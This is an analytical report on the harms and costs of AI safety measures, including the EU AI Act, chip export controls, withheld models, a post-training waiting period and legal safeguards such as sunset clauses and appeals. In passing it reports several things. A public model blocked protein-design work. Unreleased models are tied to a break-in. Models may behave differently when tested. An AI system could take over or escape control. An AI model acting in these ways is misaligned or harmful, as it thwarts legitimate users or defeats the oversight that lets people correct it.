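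Small firms face a heavier burden relative to their revenue, because some of the costs do not shrink with the size of the business. CEPS and its partners estimate that setting up a quality-management system from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000. That is 10% to 17% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in €2 million, but less than 0.02% for one that takes in €2 billion. The Act lets the smallest firms use a simplified system, which should lower their costs. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, then due in August 2026, by up to 16 months, so firms have had little chance to test any of these estimates.

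The closest thing to a measurement comes from the EU's 2018 data protection rules, which covered personal data rather than AI. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the rules took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users. But the study suggests that the main harm from a rule may be that small developers never launch some products, which surveys of compliance budgets would miss.

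American state laws vary in whom they burden. The main duties in California's 2025 law on advanced AI apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, so small firms largely escape it. California's privacy agency wrote broader rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and security audits. The agency first estimated that these rules would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, then lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion after narrowing the rules in 2025. Part of that reduction came from requiring less of businesses, as with the pollution rules that Harrington and colleagues studied.

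Some scholars think such costs are exaggerated. Abiri (2025), who favors regulation, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. He acknowledges that much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules, where one review found generally small effects on competitiveness. It is unknown whether that holds for AI start-ups, and no one has estimated how many injuries, wrongful rejections or attacks the AI laws have prevented.

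### Chip controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to keep them out of military systems. There is fairly good evidence that the restrictions hampered Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not a lack of money. In 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia, the American market leader, sells millions. The *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

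The controls also encouraged Chinese companies to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's engineers designed their V3 model around the slower connections of a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the rules. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing power. If the controls left a company with a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had, such a gain would make up most of the loss. However, Moonshot published its methods and American companies can copy them, so greater efficiency may not close the gap between Chinese and American companies. Companies everywhere want to save on computing, so some of these advances would surely have come without the controls.

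The move to Chinese chips also has more than one cause. China was subsidising its chip industry years before 2022, and in 2025 its officials discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that the US government allowed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that year that its share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang has campaigned against the controls, but Nvidia has clearly lost sales in China.

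Performance figures do not show what effect the controls had. Abiri notes that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months while the controls were in force. It might have shrunk faster without them. Kimi K3 did well on many tests but was far behind the leading American models at hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American government has also accused Moonshot, K3's developer, of using banned Nvidia chips. If that is true, K3 shows that chips get past the controls, and it is little evidence of what Chinese developers can do with Chinese chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

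Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value, relative to similar firms, when the US imposed export controls on their Chinese customers. That figure covers controls on many technologies, not only chips, and reflects what investors expected at the time. The chip controls were meant to delay Chinese weapons, but no public evidence shows whether they delayed any.

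### Models that companies keep to themselves

A company can also decide not to release a model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen anonymous sources described the debates inside the companies. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release the strongest models safely, and some want to stop training new ones. The companies' replies broadly fit the sources' account. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

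Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the model itself can still cause harm. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking incidents to unreleased models, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. An Anthropic spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The public still gets some of the benefit of models it cannot use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and other mathematicians can use the proof without having the model. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes results obtained partly with Mythos, the company's restricted line of models, when its most capable public model blocked such work. But outsiders would have asked questions that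 did not occur to the company, and nobody has tried to estimate how valuable the answers would have been.

Under restricted release, the company also decides who benefits. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers, which may have let them repair flaws before attackers found them. It now offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* to organisations it has vetted. Large hospitals and banks can probably pass the vetting more easily than small ones, so the protection may go mostly to organisations that were already well defended.

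The company keeps full access to its strongest model and can use it to build the next one. Limits on release don't address this, although the waiting periods that some have proposed would. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Fable 5's safeguards also restrict outsiders' development of advanced AI, but calls Anthropic's reasons legitimate. Park (2026) suspects a commercial motive and describes the biology safeguards as a "competitive moat" ahead of the company's stock-market listing. A sincere safeguard would give the company the same advantage, so the advantage doesn't prove that the motive is commercial. It still harms competitors and anyone who would rather not depend on one company's judgement.

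In 2026 the Trump administration banned exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over fears about hacking, then lifted the ban within weeks, according to ERP Today. Researchers could compare the output of foreign programmers and scientists before, during and after the ban, much as economists used the staggered start of baggage checks. No such study seems to have appeared.

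## How to estimate the harm of an AI safety proposal

People have to decide on most AI safety proposals before anyone has measured their effects, so they have to estimate them. Even a crude estimate can be useful. In the spring of 2011, for example, German officials could have multiplied two published figures and learned that closing reactors would probably kill several hundred people a year.

This section's example is a proposal from November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a company that has trained a much more capable model should wait before using it to improve future models. He suggests waiting 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency extend this substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan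 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

### Five steps

1. State the target risk and how the measure would reduce it. Amodei wants to prevent AI models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gives the mechanism: slower progress gives risk prevention time to keep up. India's sterilisation campaign shows what happens when nobody checks the mechanism. It was supposed to prevent famine, but better seeds and irrigation were already raising harvests.

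2. List what people will do instead. During the wait, a company's researchers can go on using its previous model, and a rival outside the rule can use its newest one. Germany's Ethics Commission expected renewables, energy saving and gas to replace the reactors, but hard coal alone replaced about half of their output.

3. Write down who loses what, and for how long. If the wait delays better models, some patients will get new treatments later. Averages can hide the people who lose most, such as the bedridden patients in the Fukushima evacuation. The duration matters too, because a temporary measure can last. The American tuberculosis studies that officials suspended in 2025 were still waiting in December 2026.

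4. Estimate each countervailing risk as a range, and leave room for harms that nobody has thought of. The forecasts for the smallpox vaccinations of 2002 missed heart inflammation. A single number also tends to lose its caveats, as happened to the estimate of 129 road deaths from baggage checks.

5. Record in advance what would show the estimate wrong. In 1976 American officials decided to vaccinate everyone against swine flu without settling what evidence would change their minds. For the waiting period, the record might say that the benefit is smaller than expected if evaluators examine three new models in a row and find no fault that they would have missed without the extra time.

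### Lists of possible side effects

Anyone working through these steps can start from existing lists, such as Bostrom's 14 ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous companies or countries. An exemption for national security might push it into the military, where fewer outsiders can check it. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap once the pause ends. A brief moratorium might become permanent. Bostrom also mentions good side effects, such as more money for safety research.

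Safety researchers have drawn up similar lists that include technical work. A method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful, and so speed up development. A weak test can give false confidence. Monitoring software that has access to everything inside a company gives hackers another way in.

These lists include no probabilities, and a critic could use them to make any proposal look reckless. Most of Bostrom's items apply more to an indefinite ban than to a wait of two or three months during which companies can still sell the new model. The worry about less scrupulous developers does apply to such a wait, as does his warning that companies may satisfy formal requirements instead of reducing risk.

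### Break-even for the waiting period

Suppose a measure lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, the catastrophe would kill L people, and the measure costs C lives through side effects and forgone benefits. As in the net-effect formula, it saves on average

N = Δp × L − C

lives. It breaks even when N is zero, which gives

required cut in probability = C ÷ L

To find C, an analyst first needs to know how long the wait would delay advanced AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated this using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies to several AI models in succession. Research continues during each wait with the previous AI model,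 which limits the delay because that model is only slightly worse.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a quicker estimate for the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He multiplied 14 days by six generations of models to get 84 days. That is more than twice the model's figure because he assumed, in Amodei's favour, that no progress happens during a wait.

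About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent one in ten of those deaths from the day it arrived, an invented figure that is surely too high for the first few years. A delay of 126 days would then lead to about 2.1 million more deaths. If the catastrophe is human extinction, L is about 8 billion, and the wait has to cut the probability of extinction by 0.027 percentage points, or 1 in 3,700. If the delay grows in proportion to the wait, a 90-day wait might cause a delay of about 190 days, which would raise the required cut to about 1 in 2,500.

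The table shows how the answer for a 60-day wait changes with the inputs.

| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost to a 126-day delay | Required cut if the catastrophe kills 8 billion | Required cut if it kills 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 210,000 | 0.003 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 2.1 million | 0.027 points | 21 points |
| 100% | 21 million | 0.27 points | Impossible (over 100 points) |

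Compared with its benefit, the harm from waiting therefore looks small if the wait protects against extinction, but very large if it protects against a disaster that kills 10 million people, unless AI would prevent few deaths. The calculation leaves out lost revenue and any good side effects, such as giving security teams time to fix flaws that the new model finds.

Nobody has measured how much the wait would reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce it, but object that his proposal would provide only about four months. Four months could still justify the wait. If a full year cut the probability of extinction by one percentage point, and 126 days cut it proportionately, the reduction would be about 0.35 points, or 13 times the break-even figure.

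The inputs also go out of date quickly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as it has historically. At that speed, Anthropic would make about as much progress in 60 days as it used to make in four months.

### When a less careful developer gets ahead

So far the calculation assumes that the same company builds superintelligence, only later. But a wait also gives rivals time to catch up. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if a careful developer gets there first, and b the higher chance if a less careful one does. Let d be the amount by which the wait lowers a, and q the chance that the wait hands the lead to the less careful developer. Then

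N = [(1 − q) × d − q × (b − a)] × L − C

Waiting helps only if the careful developer stays ahead, so the formula multiplies d by 1 − q. The next term is the added danger if the developer falls behind.

Suppose that the careful developer's risk of catastrophe, a, is 10%, the rival's, b, is 20%, and the wait lowers the careful developer's risk by one point, to 9%. Using the earlier figure of 2.1 million lives lost to the wait, it saves about 34 million lives on average if q is 5%, but loses about 10 million if q is 10%. The wait loses more lives than it saves once q is above a threshold of just under 9%. If the wait lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point, that threshold falls to 0.7%. If the wait lowers the risk by a full point but the rival's risk is only 12%, the threshold rises to about 32%.

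Deaths from the delay barely affect these results. Setting C to zero moves the first threshold only from 8.8% to 9.1%. For a measure meant to prevent extinction, how many cures a few months' delay would postpone may therefore matter much less than who would use those months to catch up.

Häggström criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. On these numbers, the refusal makes sense only if the wait achieves little or if Anthropic's rivals are considerably more dangerous than Anthropic, since falling behind rivals that are almost as safe does little harm.

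A law would bind every American company, so the remaining worry would be foreign developers, mainly Chinese ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to slow China down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Both could be right, since a lead long enough to allow a four-month delay may be much too short for a ten-year one.

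### How much does a delay cost?

In Bostrom's model, delay does far more harm than one death in ten. He assumes superintelligence would cure ageing, so people would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now and would live another 1,400 years on average. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, average life expectancy after a launch is 1,400 × (1 − x) years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

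That compares launching at once with never launching. Bostrom's main interest is in when to launch, given that safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. He lets the risk start at p₀ and shrink continuously at a rate r. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The wait that gives people alive today the longest average life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

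or zero if the formula gives a negative number. In this model, every year of waiting kills 2.5% of people, who might otherwise have lived for centuries, so waiting pays only while safety research is removing risk fast enough to make up for them.

With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait under the formula is zero if safety research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, about 8 months if it removes 10%, 2.6 years if it removes 50%, and 1.3 years if it removes 90%. A long wait makes sense only if research is fast enough for waiting to substantially reduce the risk, but not so fast that the work is soon done.

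Bostrom then adds that safety research should go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In this version, the best choice is often a pause of months or a few years at that stage. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another version, the developer launches sooner if tests go well and later if they go badly. Amodei's wait partly resembles Bostrom's pause, since it comes right after training, when there is a new model to examine.

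Soviet spies got key ideas out of Los Alamos despite its tight security. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Toby Ord concludes from his history of the atomic bomb project that rivals would be close behind any AI project too, which would leave little time for any safety work put off until the end.

One of Bostrom's simplifications exaggerates the harm of short delays. He assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year, which gives the right average remaining life expectancy. But the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, roughly a third of the rate he assumes, because much of the population is young. Using the actual rate would lengthen the 8-month wait in the example to several years.

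The paper has angered people who want AI development to slow down. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls it an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one element of a more complex view, not giving his overall verdict. He has also advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

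Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, which is the most important omission. His 2003 work showed that counting them can in theory justify very long delays. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compared the danger of launching AI with the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, and found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational. Much of the difference between a few percent and 97% comes from a moral choice about whose lives count.

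Another weakness of the simple test is that it relies on averages. Hardly anyone would accept a procedure that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years, but the test would count it as an improvement because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom's later versions give less weight to each extra year of an already long life, which makes their recommendations somewhat more cautious. He also notes that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy.

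### Slow institutions

Bostrom's argument depends on cures following quickly once superintelligence arrives. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. AI may well discover drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

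The harm from a short delay to AI depends partly on whether the slow steps that follow, such as drug trials, take a fixed time or have a queue. Suppose a drug needs eight years of trials. If AI discovers it 126 days later, patients get it 126 days later, however long the trials take. Now suppose that hospitals can run only so many trials and that promising drugs already wait two years for a place. A drug discovered 126 days later then spends less time in the queue, and patients may get it on the same day they would have without the delay.

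Slow adoption on its own doesn't remove the loss either. If AI takes 30 years to reach every hospital, and a delay moves the whole process back by 126 days, patients eventually lose 126 days of the full benefit. The loss shrinks only to the extent that something other than AI determines when the benefit arrives. If that were true of half the benefit, C in the 60-day example would fall from 2.1 million lives to about 1.1 million, and the required cut in extinction risk would halve.

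The same argument could make the wait less useful, because if institutions slow down AI's benefits, they may slow down some of its dangers too. Kapoor and colleagues also report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests, which suggests models were not yet ready to do open-ended AI research alone. But Kapoor and colleagues take self-improving AI seriously and agree that slowing change can provide valuable time.

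In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that disagreements about AI policy are still mostly about how fast AI will change the physical world. An estimate should therefore assume the same speed for AI's benefits and its dangers. Assuming that cures would arrive within months but dangers would take decades makes any delay look bad, and the opposite assumption makes any delay look good.

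### Asking experts

When nobody has data, one option is to ask experts. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, questioned 24 American experts for RAND, a research organisation. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their views. The experts assessed how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measure were.

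The participants were not optimistic about most of the measures, and by the third round they had become more sceptical about whether most were feasible. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what the lowest. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

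The study appeared in March 2026, but the experts gave their answers in January and February 2025. Since then the head of a leading AI company has asked for mandatory risk assessments and speed limits, so their judgements about feasibility may be out of date. Twenty-four people are too few to represent the field. The experts judged whole categories and did not estimate the harm of any particular proposal, so their ratings cannot be used as a value for C.

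The voluntary standards they prefer could also raise q, because careful developers are the most likely to adopt a voluntary wait and might be the only ones who do. A mandatory rule is harder to pass but gives a careless domestic rival less opportunity to get ahead. An expert could reasonably rate the voluntary version as both more feasible and more likely to backfire.

### What older cases can tell us about AI

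Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the whole economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but still finds the comparison useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence and shows which policies are likely to fail. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union refused because the plan seemed to make American dominance permanent, and a treaty that preserved America's lead in AI could fail for the same reason.

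Control of physical inputs also transfers fairly well to AI. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from few suppliers, so governments can restrict them. But unlike uranium, a model can be easily copied by anyone who obtains it. The closure studies are less useful for estimating the size of the harm. Economists knew what coal smoke does to people and which plants would burn more coal, but nobody knows what a delayed AI model would have discovered.

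Pandemics are a good guide to timing. When a danger grows exponentially, acting early is less burdensome but means relying on poor evidence, and the same would hold for AI that rapidly improves itself. The swine flu affair of 1976 also shows that officials can prepare a measure without using it yet. Estimating the odds is harder for AI. Epidemiologists had several past pandemics to estimate from and could learn within weeks how deadly a new virus was, but there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate a rate. Unlike a virus in a laboratory, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

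The comparison with counterterrorism works best for people who misuse AI, because they, like terrorists, are rare and adapt to the defences they discover. Their rarity makes false alarms a problem in both fields. If one request in a million comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless requests, it will flag about 1,000 harmless requests for every attack it catches. The comparison is much weaker for an AI system that escapes control, because its developer can examine it, test it and shut it down before it escapes, while a security agency has no such access to a terrorist it doesn't know about.

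In all three fields, the older cases can help an analyst list what people might do instead, but they should not supply the probabilities.

### When estimates differ by orders of magnitude

People disagree most about the probabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, but that many people are sceptical. People also disagreed about the danger of bird flu experiments, where two estimates differed by a factor of more than three million.

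Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% and another at 0.001%, and both think the 60-day wait would remove a tenth of it. The first expects the wait to cut the risk by one percentage point, which is 37 times the break-even figure of 0.027 points. The second expects a cut of 0.0001 points, which is less than 1/200 of the break-even figure. Better arithmetic will not settle their dispute, because they disagree about how large the risk is to begin with.

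Averaging the two views does not help much, because the higher estimate dominates the average. Anyone who gives the first person even a 3% chance of being right should support the wait, since 3% of one point is above break-even. An opponent of the wait can use the same method with a high estimate of the harm a careless rival would cause. The most extreme estimate then determines the result, unless the analyst asks what evidence supports it.

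People also disagree about what the loss L should include. If it includes trillions of people who might live in the future, the required cut C ÷ L is almost zero, so someone who cares mainly about future generations can ignore delayed cures. But a larger L doesn't reduce the danger from a careless rival, so they still need to know whether waiting lowers the probability of extinction overall.

Break-even analysis still shows what a person must believe to support a measure. A supporter of the 60-day wait who accepts the illustrative inputs must believe that it would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 3,700 and would be unlikely to put someone more dangerous in the lead. Evaluators could test parts of this within a year by counting the serious faults they find in new models during the wait and tracking how far behind the nearest rival is before and after it.

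## How to limit the harm of an AI safety proposal

An estimate of a proposal's harm made before adoption may be badly wrong, so the proposal also needs safeguards. An expiry date caps the harm even if nobody measures it, because an expired law does no further damage. Narrow scope, exemptions and binding conditions for lifting a measure also cap harm, as do cost tests and appeals if someone can enforce the result. Independent review and reports to Congress only reveal harm, and somebody else has to act on them. Compensation mostly moves the loss from the victims to taxpayers.

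Two American bills show how such limits might work for AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and *Politico* published it in October.

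### Expiry dates

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Congress attached one to Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect phone records in bulk, and then extended the deadline nine times.

| When Congress acted | New expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to March 2006 (three extensions) | End of 2009 | Congress added some safeguards, and two months later a secret court approved bulk collection |
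| December 2009 to May 2011 (four extensions) | June 2015 | Congress changed nothing, and the programme was still secret |
| June 2015 | December 2019 | Congress ended bulk collection |
| November 2019 | 15 March 2020 | Congress put the extension in a spending bill |

The sunset clause did little while the surveillance programme was secret. In 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not give other members a classified paper describing it. The deadline became useful after the 2013 leak. Senate leaders wanted to renew the law unchanged but could not find the votes, and the power lapsed for a day before Congress passed the narrower USA FREEDOM Act.

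Careful review had little to do with the final lapse. In March 2020 the House passed a three-year extension without committee revision or floor amendments, according to EFF, a digital rights group. In the Senate debate, Mike Lee complained that the government had spied on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign (*Unanimous Consent Request*, Congressional Record, 2020), but that surveillance used a different power. The two chambers never agreed on a text. By then the NSA had stopped collecting phone records because of its own errors. The lapse was also incomplete, because the old powers still apply to investigations that began before it (Congressional Research Service, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*).

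A sunset clause forces legislators to vote on renewing a power, but they can expect blame for the next attack if they let a security power lapse, and few people blame them for renewing it. Sunset clauses therefore work better if officials have to justify each renewal. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would make a provisional order against a model lapse after 45 days at most and a final order after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time. However, the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, and the same official would decide each time.

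The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on AI developers' risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. An earlier draft would have ended that restriction after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the restriction has no end date in the version introduced in July, and that it would start at once while the federal system of evaluators would take years to set up.

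### Independent review

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had influence because of its access to information, though it could not order anyone to stop collecting phone records. By law it can read classified files and question officials across the executive branch, and no more than three of its five members may belong to one party. Its findings gave Congress a trusted account of a secret programme, and the Board later recorded that the USA FREEDOM Act carried out its main recommendation. But although Congress made the Board independent in 2007, it had no full-time chair until May 2013, and it reviewed the phone records programme only after a leak had revealed it.

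In January 2025 President Trump removed the Board's three Democrats, one of whom was about to leave anyway. That left one member, a Republican. The Record reported that the Board could then neither open nor close a project, although its staff could continue work it had already approved.

Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. The law does not mention removal, but in May 2025 a federal judge ruled that firing members at will conflicts with the Board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Congress had also helped their case in 2007 by deleting a line that allowed the president to dismiss members freely. The Justice Department replied that Congress would hardly have protected members from removal without saying so, as MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court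 Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended the ruling. It later put the case on hold because the Supreme Court had agreed to hear a similar dispute over the Federal Trade Commission, according to *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025).

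The Board had good access but weak protection from the president whose agencies it reviewed. The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. It would require the biggest developers to hire licensed evaluators, who could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months. The government would receive each report at the same time as the company, so the company could not soften it first. But the commerce secretary would appoint the official who licenses the evaluators, and an administration that disliked the reports could probably replace that official.

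The evaluators would judge whether a developer limits a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. But neither bill appears to require anyone to measure afterwards the harm done by blocking a model, such as medical research that stops halfway. The Government Accountability Office could do this. The FRONTIER Act already assigns it a yearly report on the evaluators' independence, and the president cannot fire the office's head.

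### The nuclear cost test

American reactor owners have a protection that biologists and AI developers lack. A *backfit* is a new requirement for a plant that regulators have already approved. The backfit rule, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to show in a documented analysis that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost.

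Suppose a $15 million filter would lower the yearly chance of a severe accident's radiation reaching the public by 1 in 100,000, for the 20 years the plant has left. If such an accident would expose the public to 5 million person-rem, the filter prevents on average

1/100,000 × 20 × 5,000,000 = 1,000 person-rem

At $5,200 per person-rem, that is worth $5.2 million. If property damage is not counted, the filter would have to cut the risk about three times as much to pass.

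The NRC can ignore cost in two main cases: when it makes a plant comply with existing requirements, and when a change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. When the commission added the cost test in 1985, critics sued. The court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what counts as adequate protection, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*.

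The commission used both routes after Fukushima. In 2012 it ordered every plant to keep portable pumps and generators, and treated this as adequate protection. NRC staff also wanted about 30 older reactors to install filters on their emergency vents, at roughly $15 million each. Their own calculation did not justify the cost, so they cited benefits they could not quantify. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015. This was either a sensible saving or a dangerous gap, depending on the odds of an accident, which nobody knows well.

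There is little evidence on the rule's overall effect. It covers all American reactors, so there is no comparison group, and the cost test came too late for most of the expensive changes that regulators demanded during construction. Another weakness is that the rule counts the cost to the plant, including lost output, but not the deaths from coal smoke if the expense forces the plant to close and coal power replaces it.

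A similar test would suit routine AI safeguards. Before requiring a stricter filter on biology questions, an agency could compare the extra harmful requests the filter would stop with the extra harmless ones it would refuse. The test would work much less well for the worst AI risks. Nuclear engineers can calculate accident odds from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but no such figures exist for AI. Without them, officials would either fail to justify any requirement or put every requirement under the adequate-protection exception.

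### Scope and exemptions

A narrowly worded rule can still have broad effects. The USA FREEDOM Act let the NSA collect records only around a specific suspicious phone number, yet the agency collected over 500 million records in one year with 40 targets. Those drafting an AI rule should therefore estimate how many people it will affect, and not rely on narrow wording to limit its reach.

The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary restrict a model for particular users or purposes. An order could stop a model from answering questions about viruses while still letting programmers use it. To prevent evasion, the order would also cover modified copies and new models trained largely on the restricted model's output. But the law would apply only above its computing threshold. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that a law may soon miss the systems it was written for if its thresholds aren't updated.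 The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says officials could raise the Act's thresholds by regulation, but it mentions no power to lower them, which officials would need if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

Exemptions can protect people who defend against the danger a measure targets. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, added some hacking software to its list. Security researchers pointed out that the wording might require a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a software flaw. In 2017 the group exempted reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The two gain-of-function pauses suggest that medical work needs exemptions too, since only the first pause allowed them and the second halted tuberculosis studies.

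Safety testing needs an exemption too. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by an engineer who writes as prof serious, warns that uncertainty can justify a restriction that then prevents the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. A ban on using a new model should therefore let evaluators continue to study it. Romanosky and colleagues also suggest legal safe harbours, which would protect researchers from lawsuits and prosecution for honest testing. Attackers will claim to be researchers, so someone has to check applicants, but small laboratories should be able to afford the checks.

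### Appeals

An appeal helps only if it is quick and the person affected knows about the decision. In 2004 an FBI agent filled in a form wrongly and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the American no-fly list. She had to sue, and a judge didn't order the government to correct its records until 2014.

Reactor owners have had more success challenging safety decisions. In 2015 NRC staff demanded changes at two Illinois plants under the compliance exception, although the agency had already approved the same arrangements. The owner, Exelon, lost its first appeal but won a second in 2016, when senior officials found that the exception did not apply. Exelon had lawyers and engineers, and it had a written decision to challenge, whereas Ibrahim did not know why officials had stopped her.

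Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order. The secretary would have to prove that the evidence was adequate and decide within another 30 days. The secretary could also choose the hearing officer, and courts could hear only constitutional claims before a final order. A company might therefore wait about six weeks for an independent judge. Its customers would have no right to a hearing, even though a customer such as a hospital might lose more than the developer.

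### Compensation

Compensation can keep people willing to accept a precaution. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market. In 1986 Congress created a compensation fund, which it later financed with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Injured people can claim without proving fault. The fund has paid out over $5 billion, and manufacturers continued to supply vaccines. But for the smallpox vaccine, Congress provided compensation only after many health workers had already refused to volunteer.

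The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders offers no compensation, even if blocking a model proves unjustified. A compensation fund could pay a small biotechnology company that lost a tool halfway through a project, but not patients whose cure came late, because nobody could identify them. Large payments to developers might also make officials afraid to block a dangerous model, so capping those payments would be safer.

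### Conditions for lifting a measure

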